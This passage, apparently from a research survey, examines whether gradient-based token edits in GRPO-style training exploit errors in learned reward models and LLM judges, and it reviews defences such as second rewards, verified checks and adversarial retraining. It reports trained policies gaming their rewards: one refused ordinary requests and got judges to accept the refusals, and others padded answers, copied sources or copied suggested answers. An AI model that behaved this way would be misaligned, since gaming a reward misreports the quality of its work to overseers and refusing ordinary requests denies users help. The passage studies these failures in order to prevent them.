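In a test on a simulated pendulum, D'Oro and Jaśkowski trained one critic in the usual way to predict rewards, and another to match the gradient as well. The second gradually learned the correct gradient, but the first failed to predict it at all. The usual methods still learn reasonably good controllers, so a poor gradient doesn't always prevent learning.

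Similarly, a judge or reward model isn't trained to make its gradient predict how the score changes when one token replaces another. A better-trained judge may therefore not have a more useful gradient.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's remedy suggests that developers could fine-tune a copy of the judge so that its first-order estimates match the exact effects of sampled replacements. They would use this copy only to propose candidates, and the original judge would still provide the scores. But in the pendulum work, training on the slope alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski had to keep the reward error in the objective. Their method also took about twice as long to train.

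### How to measure accuracy in long completions

The closest existing measurement for longer texts is in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), which uses gradients to decide which tokens of a model's reasoning to keep. The researchers shrank the internal state at one token and one layer towards zero and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They did this on eight solutions to school mathematics problems. Among the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10% of the straight-line prediction.

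The researchers also ranked tokens by the exact effect of removing each one's internal state. The top 30% overlapped by 72% with the gradient's top 30%, compared with 30% by chance. This is encouraging, since the solutions could be up to 512 tokens long. But removing an internal state is different from replacing a token, and choosing the top 30% of positions is much easier than choosing eight changes out of millions. A median is also weak evidence about the extreme estimates that Frost-GRPO selects. DATC's large lead over its version with shuffled weights is likewise evidence that the gradient finds important positions in ordinary answers, but not that it finds the best replacement at each one.

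A direct test would compare estimated and exact changes for the same replacements. Researchers could take 100 completions of 1,000 tokens, choose 20 positions in each, and score 50 replacements at every position, with half of the new tokens above the gate's threshold and half below. The judge would read 100 million tokens. By the earlier count, that takes about as much computation as 8,000 steps of Frost-GRPO on the infilling task, or half as much if the software reuses the judge's work on the text before each changed token. Wu and colleagues adopted their gradient approximation to avoid the computation that exact scoring requires, although they need only one replacement per token.

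The most useful result would be the rank correlation between estimated and exact changes at each position, broken down by the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings and by how much text follows. If the correlation fell steadily with distance, a penalty on distant tokens like the one in TaylorGAN would help. If it was low even for nearby tokens, the more likely problem would be the judge's gradients. Calculating the correlation separately for tokens above and below the threshold, with and without the new token's own log-probability where the reward includes it, would also show what the gate does.

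The correlation could be high even if the tokens with the highest estimates were poor choices, for instance if the estimates separated hopeless tokens from reasonable ones but ranked the reasonable ones at random. The test should therefore also report how much of the best available gain the eight tokens with the highest estimates capture, and compare this with eight tokens chosen by the policy's probability. For eight-token bridges, researchers could measure this without sampling. A gate at $10^{-2}$ lets through at most 6,336 changes for a group of eight completions, and usually far fewer, so the judge could score them all.

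In long completions, even the exact score with the old continuation may be misleading. If a replacement corrects a number early in a calculation, the later steps still use the wrong number, and the judge may give the corrected version a lower score. To measure how often this happens, one could have the policy write several new continuations after each of a few hundred replacements and average their scores.

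## When does a learned reward's gradient lead to worse text?

A gradient can predict exact scores perfectly and still lead to worse text, because the reward model may give worse text a higher score. Developers fit the reward model to people's choices between ordinary answers. Those choices provide little information about how the score should change when one token changes, but a gradient search looks for the token changes that raise the score most.

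### What preference training leaves open

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the standard loss for training a reward model $r$ on a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, which takes its name from Bradley and Terry:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two whole texts. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the loss, so scores can only be compared between answers to the same prompt, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out. This does no harm in Frost-GRPO, which compares completions of the same prompt. The bigger problem is that the loss contains no derivative and the two answers in a pair usually differ in most of their tokens, so the data constrain only the combined effect of all the differences.

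Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair has one more correct fact and one more confident phrase than the rejected one. Three reward models could then fit the data equally well.

| Score | Difference on every pair | Loss | Effect of adding a fact | Effect of adding a confident phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts + phrases | 2 | 0.127 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 × facts | 2 | 0.127 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 × phrases | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | +2 |

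With the third model, the gradient points toward confident phrases regardless of the facts. Strict-improvement acceptance doesn't help, because the exact score comes from the same model and rises with every added phrase. It guarantees that no score falls, but the text can still get worse. Real preference data are less uniform than this, but reward models also pick up features, such as length, that merely accompany good answers.

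The gradient can be misleading even if it partly tracks quality. Let $J$ be the quality a careful reader would see, and treat it as a smooth function of the embeddings too. A small step of length $s$ along the reward's gradient changes quality by about

$$s\,\frac{\nabla J\cdot\nabla r}{\lVert\nabla r\rVert}$$

Suppose the learned reward's gradient $\nabla r$ is the sum of the quality gradient $\nabla J$ and an error perpendicular to it that is three times as long. Each step along $\nabla r$ then raises the reward ten times as much as it raises quality. If the error instead points partly against $\nabla J$ and is large enough, quality falls from the first step. The reward model's held-out accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure the angle between $\nabla r$ and $\nabla J$.

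Average accuracy can also hide large errors on rare text. If the policy writes a certain text once in a million answers and the reward model overrates it by 100 points, that text adds only 0.0001 to the average error, but a search for high scores may well return it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) concludes that low training error does not guarantee a good policy.

### From reward models to reasoning judges

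Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave overoptimisation its standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human raters and called it the gold model. It labelled the training pairs for other reward models, and then graded the answers that policies wrote to please those models. As optimisation went on, the learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. When they simply kept the best of several samples, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

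$$\alpha\sqrt d-\beta d$$

where $d$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the measure of distance used in the drift penalty. The gain peaks at $\sqrt d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then shrinks.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a curve of the same form, $A\sqrt d+Bd$, for gently shifting probability towards the higher-scoring texts in a fixed collection. Its first coefficient is

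$$A=\frac{\sqrt2\,\operatorname{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If human ratings and scores have a negative covariance, the texts get worse from the start. Otherwise the first gains are real, and $B$ determines how soon they begin to level off. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from rated texts, and their forecasts for other texts were more accurate than forecasts without $B$. They tested the curve up to $d=0.10$, whereas keeping the better of two samples already gives a $d$ of 0.19. The formula also covers only texts that are already in the collection. A gradient search creates new texts, so a high covariance on sampled completions is no guarantee that the edits are good.

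Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its grades from 0 to 9, then trained three policies against those judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a grade immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

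With judges that didn't reason, most policies reached the maximum grade of 9 from the judge they trained against, but by the end all of them showed severe reward hacking, as their reward kept rising while the gold judge's grades fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept improving under the gold judge. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

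| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policy's grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, first trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

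The second and fourth judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often but had opposite effects in training, so agreement on ordinary text doesn't reliably predict how well a judge works under optimisation. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a checker's held-out accuracy doesn't determine whether it gives a usable training signal.

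However, the policies in the last row had not learned to write better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of them and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and got the judge to accept the refusals as correct. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. Training with the reasoning judges had therefore led the policy to exploit an error that the gold judge also made.

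*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a similar failure when models that answer questions from retrieved documents are rewarded for staying faithful to those documents. GRPO raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9, while exact matches with the correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The models copied more and shortened their answers from 74 words to 14. GRPO also reinforced copied and empty sentences whenever they appeared in high-scoring answers. Token-level credit from a gradient would not necessarily fix this, since a reward that favours copying would also give the copied tokens high credit.

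In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model learned from surface features such as length and citations. Its reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and its answers grew by 87 words on average.

None of these studies used the reward's gradient with respect to the text, so they show how learned rewards affect policies under ordinary training, not what gradient proposals would add. In Liu and colleagues' results, policies most easily hacked the judges that didn't reason, which are also the judges best suited to gradient proposals. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This reward has a complete gradient if the judge doesn't reason, but not if it samples its reasoning first.

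### Searching for a reward model's errors in order to remove them

Two projects search for text that a reward model misjudges and then retrain the reward model on it. REFORM, by Pathmanathan and Huang, looks for clearly good answers with low scores or clearly bad answers with high scores. A language model writes these answers, and the reward model's scores for the partial text influence which of the likely tokens it picks. The search uses reward values but no gradients.

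Pathmanathan and Huang started from the 5% of training pairs that they expected to have the most influence. Adding the errors they found enlarged the training data by about a tenth, whereas RRM, an earlier method that makes new pairs from existing answers, enlarges it eightfold. They tested the retrained model on answers with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average, its accuracy fell less than the original model's, although it did slightly worse with capital letters. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these losses are only three and nine pairs and may be due to chance.

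In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to search for answers that a reward model misjudges. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards this policy for answers that the target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. The search again uses only reward values. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. They then add about 1,000 of the misjudged answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found errors. Policies could train against the resulting model for three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

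The search stopped finding errors after two rounds, but the model may still have had some that this kind of search couldn't find. Neither project tried a gradient search, which might find others because it tests small changes that a policy may rarely write.

### Do gradient proposals reach flaws sooner?

Ordinary training can only reinforce a flaw that the policy happens to write, which is an accidental safeguard. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much this matters using a small Qwen2.5 policy, math problems and seven judges. For each of 14 known patterns of worthless answers, they multiplied how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. The result, which they call the pattern's exposure, is the expected number of accepted answers per training step.

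Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in a batch of 256 answers took hold, and the time until a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. The unmodified policy wrote such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Without the planting, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps.

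A gradient search could remove much of this protection. In these runs, each pattern appeared in 234 to 804 accepted answers before it took hold. Suppose a flaw requires one token that the policy writes in one answer in 10,000. With 256 answers per step, sampling alone would take about 12,000 steps to produce the token 300 times. If a gradient search found the token for one prompt in ten, with 32 prompts per step, the search would need about 94 steps. Reinforcement would shorten both times. But this calculation assumes that the gradient ranks the token highly. Also, the patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied take up the whole answer, so changing one token in an ordinary solution would not produce one.

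Changing one token in a plausible text may do little damage, and Bukharin and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared Adv-RM with an older method that replaces words with synonyms, which they gave 50 attempts per prompt. They counted a strict success when the target model rated the changed answer above average while the gold model rated it far below the normal range. The synonym method had no strict successes on 128 prompts, whereas Adv-RM's policy succeeded on more than 90%. However, this criterion counts only terrible answers, and changing a few words seldom makes an ordinary answer terrible. It would miss a small loss of quality that training could reinforce thousands of times. The synonym method also tries to preserve meaning, which Frost-GRPO's search does not.

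Small edits can also add up during training. Once the policy has learned one edit, the next parents may already contain it, and the search can add another.

A one-token change can also be large when measured by KL divergence. If a third of the improved group consists of a text that the policy writes only once in 1,000 tries, and the other completions keep their relative frequencies, the group's distribution is about 1.7 nats from the policy, roughly the same as when keeping the best of 13 samples. A single update moves the policy only a small part of the way toward that distribution.

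The argument for limited damage therefore has evidence from single edits but none from a whole training run. On faster discovery, Lyu and colleagues provide good evidence that rarity delays exploitation, but no one has tested whether gradient proposals remove the delay. The closest evidence on gradients comes from Lin and Zhang, who found that guidance did more harm when applied to a whole text at once than when applied to a few inserted tokens.

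### Which defences would hold?

The probability gate excludes many of the strangest errors. Raising its threshold from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ would make it safer, and did not clearly lower the best score in the tests by Renard and colleagues. A policy that writes 256 answers per step would produce a token with probability $10^{-2}$ about 2.6 times per step even without the search, provided the text before it is common. Sampling would probably soon find any flaw in the reward that involves such a token, so the gradient would add little risk. But no threshold protects against errors that involve common words, such as a preference for length or confidence.

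A drift penalty mostly delays reward hacking. Liu and colleagues found that adding one could not prevent it when the judges didn't reason. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model learned arithmetic from prompts that included a suggested answer, which was usually wrong. Training on a flawed reward raised that reward to 0.959 but lowered accuracy from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318, because the model learned to copy the suggestion. With a drift penalty ten times as strong, accuracy was still 0.798 at the end of training, but the model was already copying the suggestion 42% of the time. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier and the models refused more questions.

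The penalty is weak against large errors in the reward. At the strength Renard and colleagues used, one extra nat of reward offsets a 22,000-fold drop in a text's probability. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail altogether if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough.

A more promising defence is to accept a candidate only if it also raises the score from a second reward that the search doesn't use. Because the search doesn't follow the second reward's gradient, it doesn't steer candidates towards that reward's errors. The second reward also needs no gradient or shared vocabulary, so it could be a judge that reasons, a model behind an API, or a program. If it wrongly approved one in ten flawed candidates, they would enter the group a tenth as often, and by the relation Lyu and colleagues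 found, the flaw would need about ten times as long to take hold.

This protection ends once the policy writes the flaw itself, because the vote covers only candidates and the first reward alone scores the parents. It is also much weaker if the two rewards share errors, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did. The second reward must be strict too, because a lenient one would reject few bad candidates. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen judge at its default setting accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question instead of saying they didn't know.

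Checking a small sample of completions against the truth would protect parents too, but only if training uses the checks properly. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, replacing 5% of the flawed rewards with verified ones left accuracy at 0.320, and replacing 20% raised it only to 0.448. Using the verified results to correct the flawed reward did prevent the collapse. A standard correction for a randomly chosen fraction $\rho$ of completions with verified reward $v$ is

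$$r+\frac{v-r}{\rho}$$

The other completions keep their reward $r$, so every completion's reward averages $v$. The correction adds noise because, at 5%, it multiplies every error by 20. For open-ended writing, $v$ is often expensive to obtain.

Averaging the gradients of an ensemble of reward models reduces errors that differ from model to model, by half if there are four independent models. It doesn't remove errors that all the models learned from the same data. According to Bukharin and colleagues, earlier studies found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Their tests also suggest that penalising disagreement between the models would do little for Frost-GRPO. Disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with quality on ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 on the extreme answers that Adv-RM found. A plausible completion with one new token is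 probably closer to the ordinary answers.

Retraining the reward model on accepted candidates would address the cause more directly. A parent and its candidate differ in one token, so a human preference between them provides information that ordinary pairs leave out. Suppose the model scores the candidate 2 points higher and a reader prefers the parent. The loss on this pair is 2.13, compared with 0.127 if the reader had preferred the candidate, so training would strongly correct the score for that change. The labels would have to come from people or an independent judge. Adv-RM can assume that the text it finds is worse, but many Frost-GRPO candidates are real improvements, and labelling them all as worse would train new errors into the model.

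The retraining would also have to continue as the policy changes. In a document-ranking system, *Re³Rank* (2026) trains a text generator through a scorer's gradient while the scorer keeps learning. Joint training improved the two ranking measures by 0.35 and 0.40 points over training the scorer alone, while reinforcement learning against a fixed scorer helped little. These improvements are small, and they don't show whether joint training prevents overoptimisation. No published experiment has retrained a preference model on candidates from a gradient search, but the labelling need not be extensive, since Adv-RM needed only about 1,000 new pairs per round.
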